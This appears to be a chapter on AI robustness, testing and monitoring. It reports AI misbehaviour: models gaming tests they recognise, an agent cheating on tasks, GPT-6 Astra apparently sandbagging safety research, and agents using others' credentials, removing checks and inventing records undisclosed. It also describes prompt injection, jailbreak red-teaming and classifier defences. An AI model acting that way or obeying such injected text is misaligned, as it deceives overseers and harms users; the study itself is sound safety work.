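KataGo looks much stronger in ordinary play. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one, but he needed a two-stone head start. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) quotes him as saying that he still couldn't be confident of beating it consistently, even with that advantage. The match doesn't show whether the 2026 program is still vulnerable to the cyclic attack, because Shin won by ordinary play.

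*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already adopted, was to add examples of the cyclic attack to KataGo's training. For the second, the researchers put KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary looked for new attacks and KataGo learned to resist them. For the third, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's design was to blame. They then trained new adversaries against each resulting program. The table shows how often the adversaries won. The 27 percent figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research.

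| Defence | New attack | Positions the program examines per move | Games the attack won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on examples, December 2023 version | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on examples, December 2023 version | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| Training on examples, December 2023 version | "Gift", in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on examples, May 2024 version | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
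| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, by the adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, by an adversary from outside the rounds | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, by an adversary from outside the rounds | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped KataGo, which usually beat the attacks it had trained against and was harder to exploit when it examined more positions. But its training didn't generalise to new cyclic attacks, even though these look to a person like minor variations on the old one and a novice can learn to avoid them. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is that these programs learn through self-play. A program that only plays copies of itself may rarely meet the positions it misjudges.

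Tseng and colleagues argue that if robustness is this hard to achieve in Go, which has fixed rules and few possible moves, it will probably be harder in open-ended uses. Wang and colleagues acknowledge, though, that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Howe and colleagues found that among language models without safety training, larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. In judging film reviews, an attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in one family and less than 20 percent of the time against the largest. But in recognising spam, one model was easier to attack than another despite having over 50 times as many parameters. Developers therefore cannot count on greater skill to make a model robust.

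### A weakness that many systems share

Robustness matters for other harms mainly when many organisations rely on systems with the same weakness. Suppose ten banks each use a program to detect fraudulent payments, and each program has a 1 percent chance of failing badly in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten programs fail in the same year is 1 in 10²⁰. If all the banks use the same model, and any trick that defeats it works at every bank, the chance is 1 in 100. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but the banks can cover one another's losses only if their programs don't all fail at once.

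Buying from different suppliers may give less protection than it appears. People have used the cyclic attack to beat several Go programs by different developers, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. Without further training, the adversary that Wang and colleagues trained against KataGo won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but notable for an adversary that loses even to amateurs. An attacker could therefore look for a weakness in a model that anyone can download, then use it against a commercial model they can't inspect.

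Greater robustness would make such joint failures less likely, but it would not help translators who lose their work to a program that translates well. Robustness can also make some harms worse. Protesters may try to hide from a government's facial recognition cameras with make-up or patterned clothing, and a more robust system would identify them anyway.

### Whether safety requires adversarial robustness

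Some researchers treat adversarial robustness as a condition of safety. The argument can be set out as follows:

1. Someone, or some training process, searches for inputs that make an AI system fail.
2. The search finds failures that ordinary tests miss.
3. Some of these failures would cause serious harm.
4. Nothing outside the AI system would prevent that harm.
5. An AI system is therefore unsafe unless it is adversarially robust.

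Attackers or optimizers search for failures in public chatbots, fraud detectors and reward models. Probably nobody searches for failures in a program that forecasts a bakery's sales from its own till receipts, and nobody was searching for them in the Uber car, which failed in ordinary traffic. There is good evidence that such searches find failures that ordinary tests miss. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the Go program KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited its weakness before they did. Losing a game of Go hurts nobody, but similar failures could cause serious harm in other uses.

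The weakest premise is that nothing outside the system would prevent the harm. A supplier that screens orders for dangerous chemicals can stop a poisoner whom a chatbot has helped, and a bank can call a customer before releasing a large payment. A model that is easy to fool can therefore be part of a safe arrangement. But attackers will look for weaknesses in the outside measures too, and some of those measures are AI systems. A more defensible conclusion is that if someone is searching for failures that could do serious harm, the model, controls and people together have to withstand the search.

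Critics have also questioned whether research on adversarial robustness studies the right problem, since real attackers rarely need to limit themselves to changes people can't see. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that researchers who study an attack for security reasons should give at least one convincing example of a real system that faces it. This criticism is a good reason to distrust robust accuracy measured only against faint changes to an image. It is a weaker objection to later work, because the Go adversaries obeyed the rules of the game and tests of language models usually let the attacker write anything.

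Another criticism, concerning accidents, is that systems built to withstand attacks may not cope better with rare natural events, though Hendrycks and colleagues hoped they would. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) compares how image classifiers perform on artificially altered pictures and on new pictures that differ naturally from their training data. Robustness to the artificial changes at best weakly predicted robustness to the natural ones, and only training on more varied data helped with several kinds of natural change. A developer worried about snow should therefore collect pictures of snow before trying adversarial training. The finding doesn't affect the case for robust reward models, because the unusual answers they have to judge come from optimisation rather than from natural variation.

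The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that safety is not a property of a model alone, because a harmful request can look identical to a legitimate one. Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot to translate the same polite letter asking for a payment, and one of them is a fraudster. The chatbot can help all 100 or refuse them all, but however robust it is, it can't tell from the letter which person is the fraudster.

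Information from outside the conversation, such as the customer's identity or the history of the account, may show whether a request is harmful. But a fraudster can forge documents or spread requests over many accounts, so the programs that check this information have to be robust too. Many harmful requests are also recognisable once someone sees through the disguise. A model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent should also refuse when the user presents the question as a scene in a play. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection therefore limits what robustness can achieve, but robustness is still necessary.

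### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack by a third party, in which the user is innocent and the developer may have been careful. Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant to summarise her new emails, and one from a stranger tells the assistant to forward her latest bank statement to an outside address. The assistant receives her request and the stranger's instruction as text in the same input. If it mistakes the stranger's instruction for one of hers, it sends the statement.

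This is a breach of security, which means protecting systems and information against attackers. Safety means protecting people from harm, whether or not anyone attacks. A breach can be harmless, as when an intruder copies a price list that the shop was about to publish. The Tempe crash caused harm without a breach, and the theft of the bank statement is a breach that also causes harm.

It is harder to say whether the theft is misuse or an accident. The stranger deliberately made an AI system do harm, which is misuse if planting text in an email counts as using the assistant. If it doesn't, the woman is the only user, and the theft is an accident because neither she nor the people responsible for the assistant intended the harm. The first reading is better because it takes account of the person who planned the theft. A burglar who tricks someone else's guard into opening a door has used the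 guard, and the stranger used the assistant in the same way.

The label a developer gives the case affects how it responds. If the developer treats the case as ordinary misuse, it may ban the victim, whose account sent the statement. It may also train the assistant to refuse harmful requests, but forwarding a bank statement is harmless when the owner asks for it. If the developer treats the case as an accident, it will examine its own design, but it may test the fix only against the original email and not against versions rewritten by an attacker. Treating the case as a security breach avoids both errors because it directs attention to the attacker as well as to the weakness in the assistant.

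It also suggests a better defence than trying to detect malicious text before the model acts on it, as developers often do. *AutoDojo* (2026), a test of defences against prompt injection, keeps rewording the planted instructions until they get past the defence. If a developer trains a detector on the successful versions, an attacker can always run the program again against the new detector.

The two strongest defences in the test, CaMeL and ROPE, restrict where the details of each action may come from, so they do not depend on recognising malicious text. In the example, the assistant could take a recipient's address from the woman's request but not from the body of a stranger's email. The planted line might still mislead the model, but the statement would not go out. *AutoDojo* reports results from single runs, so small differences between defences may be due to chance.

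Such restrictions make an assistant less useful. The woman might want it to send a form to the address in an email from her dentist, and a strict rule would block that too. The developer could have the assistant ask her to confirm the address, but people who see many such requests may approve them without reading them.

The same restrictions can prevent harm when there is no attacker. Suppose a company's internal web page reminds staff to delete old customer records, and an AI agent reading the page to answer a question deletes them. This is an accident, because nobody meant to cause harm. It has the same cause as the theft of the bank statement, since in both cases the agent obeys text it was only supposed to read.

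## Testing before release

Before release, developers can test for accidents by estimating how often a system fails in ordinary use. They can test for misuse by checking whether the system could help someone do serious harm and how hard its safeguards are to defeat. Other harms are harder to test for, because much of what a developer would want to measure does not exist until many people use the system.

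### Estimating a failure rate

Suppose a developer gives an assistant 10,000 ordinary tasks and sees no harmful error. The assistant may still fail occasionally, because a rare failure might not have come up. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

For *n* = 10,000 trials and a failure rate of *p* = 0.0003, the chance of seeing no failures is about 5 percent. A higher failure rate would make that result less likely, so 3 in 10,000 is the upper limit on the failure rate at 95 percent confidence. For any large number of trials without a failure, the limit is about 3/*n*.

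If people use the assistant 100 million times a day, a rate of 3 in 10,000 means 30,000 failures daily. The true number may be much lower, but the test cannot rule out 30,000. To bring this upper limit down to one failure a day, the developer would need 300 million trials without a failure.

The calculation assumes the trials are independent. If the developer asks 100 questions 100 times each, and failure depends mainly on the question, the test covers only 100 cases and the limit is about 3 percent. The calculation also assumes test inputs resemble real ones. OpenAI's fixed tests of the GPT-4o update did not measure sycophancy, so running them more often would not have revealed it.

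Testing before release assumes that the test inputs resemble those the system will receive in use, and attackers deliberately choose inputs that break this assumption. If an assistant receives 100 million ordinary inputs a day and fails on one in a billion, users will encounter a failure by chance about once every ten days. An attacker who finds an input that causes the failure can send it 1,000 times in an afternoon. The failure rate on ordinary inputs is almost useless for predicting how long an attacker will need to find such an input. Results on a fixed set of known attacks are also a poor guide, because attackers adapt.

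### Forecasting rare failures

Developers can learn more from the same number of test inputs by measuring how close the model came to failing on each. A language model's answers to the same question vary, so it may occasionally give dangerous instructions in response to a request it nearly always refuses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance of this the request's elicitation probability. Researchers can often calculate it from the probabilities the model gives to each possible next token, even if they never see a harmful answer.

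After release, a model receives many more requests than in testing, and the most dangerous of them will probably have a higher elicitation probability than any in the test. Jones and colleagues forecast how much higher:

1. They measure the elicitation probability *p* of each test request.
2. They convert it into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*.
3. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
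4. They extend the line to the rarer requests that the model will meet after release.

Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 test requests have an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 10⁸, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have one of at least 1 in 10⁴. The exponent has halved, and if the straight-line trend continues, it halves again with each further tenfold step. The riskiest request in 10,000 would produce the harmful answer about 1 time in 100, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1 time in 10. A developer who tested 1,000 requests would probably have seen no harmful answer, but could still predict that some would appear soon after release.

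Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used at most 1,000 requests to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. They were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they give a developer false confidence.

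The method also worked when nobody was trying to cause harm. Jones and colleagues gave a model thousands of different standing instructions, like those a company writes when it builds a product on the model. They then forecast how likely the model was, under the worst of these instructions, to choose answers such as gaining power or avoiding being switched off on multiple-choice questions. The average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method.

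A tenfold error is large, but a forecast can still show that a problem needs fixing before release. A more serious limitation is that the largest simulated release was only about 1,000 times the size of the test, whereas popular models receive billions of requests a day. Most of the misuse experiments also measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, although a model can give the same information in many ways. Above all, the method assumes that requests after release come from the same source as those in the test. Unlike real attackers, the simulated attackers did not change their approach when the model refused.

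Developers can search deliberately for inputs that cause failures. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search can find failures too rare to matter in practice and miss others that are outside the inputs it covers. Finding a failure this way shows that it is possible, but not how often users will encounter it.

### Whether a model is able to help

A developer can argue in two ways that misuse should not prevent a release. It can argue that the model cannot help much with serious harm, in which case it hardly matters whether the safeguards work. Or it can accept that the model can help and argue that the safeguards will stop people from using that ability. A developer that plans to publish the weights has to rely mainly on the first argument, because anyone who downloads the weights can easily remove the model's trained refusals and disable any filters.

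Testers check for dangerous abilities with capability evaluations, usually with safeguards switched off. A model that succeeds has the ability, but one that fails may have it too, because the testers may not have given it the right tools or enough time. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, says it raised one model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. This took two weeks of work on the software and instructions around the model. Testing only the original version would have underestimated the model's ability.

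It is becoming hard to argue that the most capable models are safe because they lack dangerous abilities, at least in hacking. In December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both broken through the simulated network of a fictional company, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI had spent five months building the test, and GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours and no human help.

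AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" because it thinks the models can probably do more. But nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result does not show that the models could break into a well-defended company. Even so, OpenAI cannot rely on the models being incapable of attacks. OpenAI had already concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, as the blogger thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, so the case for releasing the model depends on safeguards.

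### Uplift and the biology trial

A dangerous ability matters less if people can easily get the same help elsewhere. Researchers can use a randomised trial to measure a system's uplift, or how much it adds to the other means available. They divide the success rate of people with the system by that of people without it. A result of 1 means the system made no difference, and 2 means it doubled the chance of success.

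*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

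The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the chance of success by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. So few people finished that the trial could not have reliably detected a moderate effect. By a standard calculation, it would have needed roughly 300 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate.

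Other results suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8 percent of the people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Those with AI also succeeded about six days earlier on average. Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI raises the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

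AI seems to help much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to language models raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. AISI found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times higher odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus than those with only the internet.

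The laboratory trial suggests some reasons for the difference. The models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a novice could not easily spot these errors. The work also takes manual skill, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful source. A company that tests only a model's answers may therefore overestimate how much the model would help a novice in a laboratory.

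The trial is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which are considerably more capable. OpenAI has concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra and its companion model GPT-6.2 Sol meet its High threshold for biology and chemistry, the level below Critical. According to thezvi, they did slightly worse than before on the tests for the High level and slightly better on those for the Critical level. A threshold is a judgement about what a model could do, so it cannot be converted into a ratio like the trial's. Researchers would have to repeat the trial with newer models to find out whether those models help novices more in a laboratory.

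### How long safeguards withstand experts

A developer can support its claim that its safeguards are sufficient with red teaming, in which people try to defeat them with permission. AISI reports how long its experts took to find a universal jailbreak, one that works for a wide range of harmful requests. Davies, who leads AISI's red team, gives further figures in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports a more recent test. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, instead estimates what an attack would cost.

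| Source | System | Harmful requests | Effort or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | A leading system from 2024–25 | Biological | 10 minutes |
| AISI | A leading system released six months later | Biological | Over 7 hours |
| Davies | Not named | Biological | 5 hours |
| Davies | Not named | Other subjects | 10 minutes |
| The Star | OpenAI's newest chatbot in May 2026 | Hacking | About 6 hours |
| FAR.AI | Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, July 2026 | Chemical, biological or hacking | Under $300 each |
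| FAR.AI | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Chemical, biological or hacking | Not defeated in the test |

The rise from 10 minutes to over 7 hours shows that a developer can make its safeguards much harder to defeat. But the rise is based on two systems, so it does not show that safeguards in general are improving at a steady rate. A developer may also protect one subject well and neglect others, so a result for biology is weak evidence about fraud. AISI found almost no relationship between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack. Its experts attribute differences in resistance mainly to how much work companies put into their defences.

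FAR.AI's testers did not defeat two of the models, but this shows only that those models withstood the amount of effort the testers made. AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025.

Seven hours of an expert's time may deter a lone amateur, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer. A state or a criminal organisation could easily spare that much expert time. An expert also needs to find a jailbreak only once and can then pass it on to novices. However, a successful jailbreak does not always lead to harm. AISI measures whether the model complies, not whether its answer is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

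The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has proposed combining ease of attack with uplift. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes its draft for hacking. Testers score each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The added ability matters most. If a jailbroken chatbot helps someone overload a website, but criminals already sell that service, the jailbreak scores 0 for added ability. That score may change in two years, because the alternatives will have changed. The Forum is still collecting comments and advises against relying on the draft yet.

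A newer model can be easier to attack than an older one, as with the versions of Tulu 3. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol had become less resistant to jailbreaks in some respects, and adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse.

### Effects that appear only with wide use

Some harms to individuals can be studied before a general release. AISI's methods include randomised trials that test whether people become emotionally dependent on an AI system. A developer could run such a trial with a few hundred volunteers, but a two-week trial would miss harms that develop over months, such as clinicians losing skill after relying on AI to find tumours.

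Harms that depend on how many people use a system are harder to test for. Suppose publishers want 100,000 pages translated a month, and 1,000 translators do 100 pages each. In a field experiment (one run in an ordinary workplace instead of a laboratory), researchers give 50 of them a program that doubles their speed. Those 50 now translate 200 pages each, taking 5,000 pages of work from the other 950, who fall to about 95 pages each. The experiment would correctly show that the program helps those who have it. But if all 1,000 translators used it and demand stayed the same, 500 of them could do all the work.

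The experiment misses the job losses because the program also affects people who don't have it, so researchers can't use them to see what would have happened if nobody had it. Researchers can partly solve this by comparing whole markets, for instance by giving the program to every translator in one language and none in another. This costs much more and still misses effects that cross from one market to the other.

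Simulation lets researchers study the effects of wide use before it happens, but they have to supply the assumptions. In the example, if translation became cheaper and publishers ordered twice as many pages, all 1,000 translators would keep their work. A simulation can show that the result depends mostly on how publishers respond to lower prices, so researchers know what to measure, but it cannot predict that response. It is even less informative about a new product if nobody knows what people will use it for.

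Staged release gives developers data from real use while limiting the harm from failures. A developer offers the system to a small group, looks for problems and then admits more people. If a system fails once in a million uses, limiting it to 1 percent of an eventual 100 million daily uses produces about one failure a day instead of 100. The developer can then repair the fault before expanding the release.

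A developer can also choose the first group to get access to a model based on what that group can find or fix. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but did not release it publicly, because it feared the model could find and exploit weaknesses in networks around the world. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (News Times, 2026) reports that AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive access for testing.

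However, early users often differ from later ones. Professionals who sign up for a trial may check a chatbot's advice more carefully than a lonely teenager would. Like the experiment with 50 translators, a release to 1 percent of employers will also not reveal a harm that appears only when most of them adopt the system. The developer must also be willing to stop, even though competitors may win customers every month it waits. A developer that has published the weights can no longer go back a stage.

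### Models that recognise a test

Even a well-designed test can give misleading results if the model recognises it and behaves differently as a result. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and it is becoming more common. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. OpenAI found more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

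*WARP*, a study of AI agents that use a web browser, provides evidence that models behave better when told they are being tested. On one set of prompt injection tests, attacks succeeded 10.9 percentage points less often when the researchers added a statement that the task was an evaluation. Unrelated text of the same length had no such effect. A developer whose test is easy to recognise could therefore overestimate how well its agent will resist attacks in real use.

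*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, examines whether agents respect warnings and restrictions that they come across during a task. It compares tests with similar situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. All six models did worse in the tests, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models wrote that they were being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of the test cases, but in only 4.6 to 23.5 percent of the real ones.

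The models' results depended on what they thought the test was for. When a model correctly guessed that it was supposed to respect warnings, it did so 61.3 percent of the time. When it guessed that the test was about resisting prompt injection, it did so only 22.8 percent of the time, presumably because it took the warning for text planted by an attacker. In a further experiment by Hsu and Arnesen, telling models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them the test's real purpose improved their results substantially, and telling them a wrong one worsened them.

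This could also explain the results of an informal test of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave the model a task that it could complete by cheating. It cheated in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. That sentence revealed the purpose of the test as well as its existence. The previous version, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57 percent of attempts without the sentence and 53 percent with it. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

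Developers cannot apply a standard correction for evaluation awareness, because its effect on test results depends on the model and on what the model takes the test to be. Test results can still be useful for comparing models. In Hsu and Arnesen's study, models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, as OpenAI points out in *How we measure alignment*. The study covers only six models, and its real cases match the tests only approximately.

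A model might also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. This would undermine the argument that a model is unable to help with serious harm, because that argument assumes the model did its best. AISI said in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models could sandbag when told to, but that it had not caught one doing so of its own accord.

OpenAI has since reported something similar. GPT-6 Astra met about 10 percent of the hidden marking criteria on coding tasks described as safety research, but about 16 percent on matched tasks described as work on making AI more capable. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi quotes the company as saying that its monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. Marcus Williams of OpenAI says there is no evidence that the model was following a strategy. He thinks it may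 have found the tasks suspicious but not wanted to refuse them openly. Even if he is right, testers have reason to worry, because a test of whether a model can help make a weapon looks more suspicious than most safety research.

Developers can make a test harder for a model to recognise by building it from real use. OpenAI takes past conversations, removes details that identify the user and has a new model continue them. For agents, a second model simulates their tools' responses. The agent may still notice inconsistencies in those responses, and later models may recognise a test that earlier ones did not. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* also suggests limiting what models learn about evaluations during training and directly suppressing their awareness that they are being tested.

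OpenAI also uses other AI agents as auditors. They change the task and its surroundings, adapting each attempt to how the model responded to the last. They have found models using other people's passwords and similar credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost ones without telling the user.

The most realistic tests can be dangerous. AISI gave agents internet access in a hacking test because a real attacker would have it, and some of the agents acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests and resumed most of its work only after tightening control of internet access and monitoring the tests as they ran. Cutting an agent off from the internet protects outsiders, but it gives the agent one more sign that it is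 in a test.

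## Monitoring after release

After release, a developer can study how people actually use a system instead of imagining it. The developer may be able to detect accidents from the system's confidence or the inputs it receives, and misuse from what users ask for. Many other harms show up only in statistics about large groups of people, which developers mostly don't collect.

### Calibration and unfamiliar inputs

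A system's stated confidence can tell people which answers to check if the system is calibrated, meaning, for example, that 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right. To measure this, researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share that were right:

Calibration error = Σ (*n*ᵢ ÷ *N*) × |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

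Here *n*ᵢ is the number of answers in group *i* and *N* is the total. Suppose a program reads 1,000 scans. On 800 of them it is 95 percent confident and is right 94 percent of the time. On the other 200 it is 70 percent confident but is right only half the time. The calibration error is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.048, and most of it comes from the smaller group.

If the hospital has a radiologist recheck those 200 scans, she can correct 100 of the program's 148 errors. The other 48 are in scans she doesn't recheck, because the program reported high confidence for them. A program could have a calibration error of zero and still not help the hospital choose which scans to recheck, for example if it reported 85 percent confidence for every scan and was right 85 percent of the time.

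To monitor a system's accuracy, someone also has to find out the right answers. A hospital learns the right diagnosis for many patients, though it may take months to discover a missed tumour. The developer of a chatbot seldom learns whether the chatbot's advice was correct.

Developers can detect unfamiliar inputs without knowing the correct outputs for them. One method measures how far a network's internal representation of a new input lies from those of its training examples. The developer sets a threshold that, say, 1 in 100 ordinary inputs exceeds. A car can slow down when an input passes the threshold, and a company can count how often this happens. If a system reads 10,000 ordinary medical scans a day, about 100 should exceed the threshold, with a standard deviation of about 10. If the count jumps to 160 on the day a hospital installs a new scanner, chance is very unlikely to be the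 cause, and engineers can investigate before anyone is hurt.

The program may read the new scanner's images correctly, so an alarm doesn't prove that anything is wrong. The method also misses errors on familiar inputs. It would not have caught the sycophantic GPT-4o update, because users were still sending the same kinds of messages.

Developers also depend on incident reports from users and deployers, who can see effects outside the system, such as a patient taking the wrong dose. But people report only the failures they notice and connect with the system. Reports of near misses, in which a failure could have caused harm but didn't, reveal faults before they injure anyone. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and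 sharing near misses.

### Misuse and the base-rate problem

Developers use classifiers, programs that sort text into harmful and harmless, to detect misuse. An input classifier checks the user's request before the model answers. An output classifier checks the answer, often while the model is still generating it, and can cut it off. It can catch a harmful answer to a request that looked harmless.

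Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose people have 10 million conversations a day with a chatbot and 100 of them are harmful. A filter catches 95 percent of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest:

1. It catches 0.95 × 100 = 95 harmful conversations.
2. It wrongly flags 0.001 × 9,999,900 ≈ 10,000 harmless ones.
3. The share of alarms that are real is 95 ÷ 10,095, or about 0.9 percent.

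In general, if a share π of conversations is harmful, and the filter catches a share *t* of these and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, then

Share of alarms that are real = π*t* ÷ (π*t* + (1 − π)*f*)

For half of the alarms to be real, *f* would have to fall to about 1 in 105,000. If each of the 10,095 alarms took five minutes to check, the developer would need about 105 full-time reviewers.

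A second classifier that examines only the flagged conversations makes the problem manageable. If it recognises 95 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones, about 90 real alarms and 100 false ones remain, few enough for two reviewers to check. However, it misses five more harmful conversations. Because this classifier reads only about a thousandth of the traffic, it can be slower and more expensive than the filter.

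The calculation assumes that the two classifiers make different mistakes. If both react to the word "poison", the second will also flag most of the crime writers and worried parents whom the first flagged.

Developers can also review whole accounts. Suppose an account has 20 conversations in a month, and three flags trigger a review. With the filter above, and if its errors are independent, an innocent account has roughly a one in a million chance of reaching three flags. If all 20 conversations are harmful, even a poor filter that catches only 30 percent of them will reach three flags about 96 percent of the time. In practice the errors aren't independent. A toxicologist's ordinary questions, for example, may set off the filter every day. A careful criminal can also spread requests over many accounts. Account review also requires the developer to keep and search people's conversations, which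 reduces their privacy.

An alarm prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. Two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's staff let their test continue after an alarm.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on a monitoring system of this kind. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the original version, which had separate classifiers for inputs and outputs. Anthropic trains the classifiers on artificial examples generated from a written "constitution" that lists which kinds of content are acceptable and which are not, so it can cover a new danger by amending the text and training again. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes the successor, reports that the original refused 0.38 percent of real traffic and increased computation by 23 percent.

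Attackers could get past the original by disguising a request or an answer so that neither looked harmful alone. The successor therefore reads both together, in stages:

1. A linear probe, which is a linear classifier that reads numbers from the model's internal activity, checks every exchange. The model has already computed these numbers, so the probe costs almost nothing. For one model with 27 billion parameters, it would take about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.
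2. If the probe's score passes a threshold, which happens for about 5.5 percent of traffic, a separate classifier examines the exchange.
3. A weighted average of the two scores decides whether the system refuses.

Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of the probe and the separate classifier are more independent than the errors of two separate classifiers, which is why combining the probe with the classifier works well.

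The table compares this system with three earlier designs. Red-teamers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets a system to answer more than five of the questions at least half as fully as an unprotected model would.

| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic refused |
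|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation: separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading request and answer together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the saving in computation. If the last-generation system added 23 percent to the computation needed to run a model, as the original did, the newest would add less than 1 percent. The improvement in refusals is smaller than Cunningham and colleagues' comparison of 0.05 percent with the original's 0.38 percent suggests. Their own version of the last-generation system refused only 0.073 percent, and two of the intermediate designs refused less than the newest.

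The evidence for greater robustness is weaker still. At the last generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. The systems also protected different models, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests.

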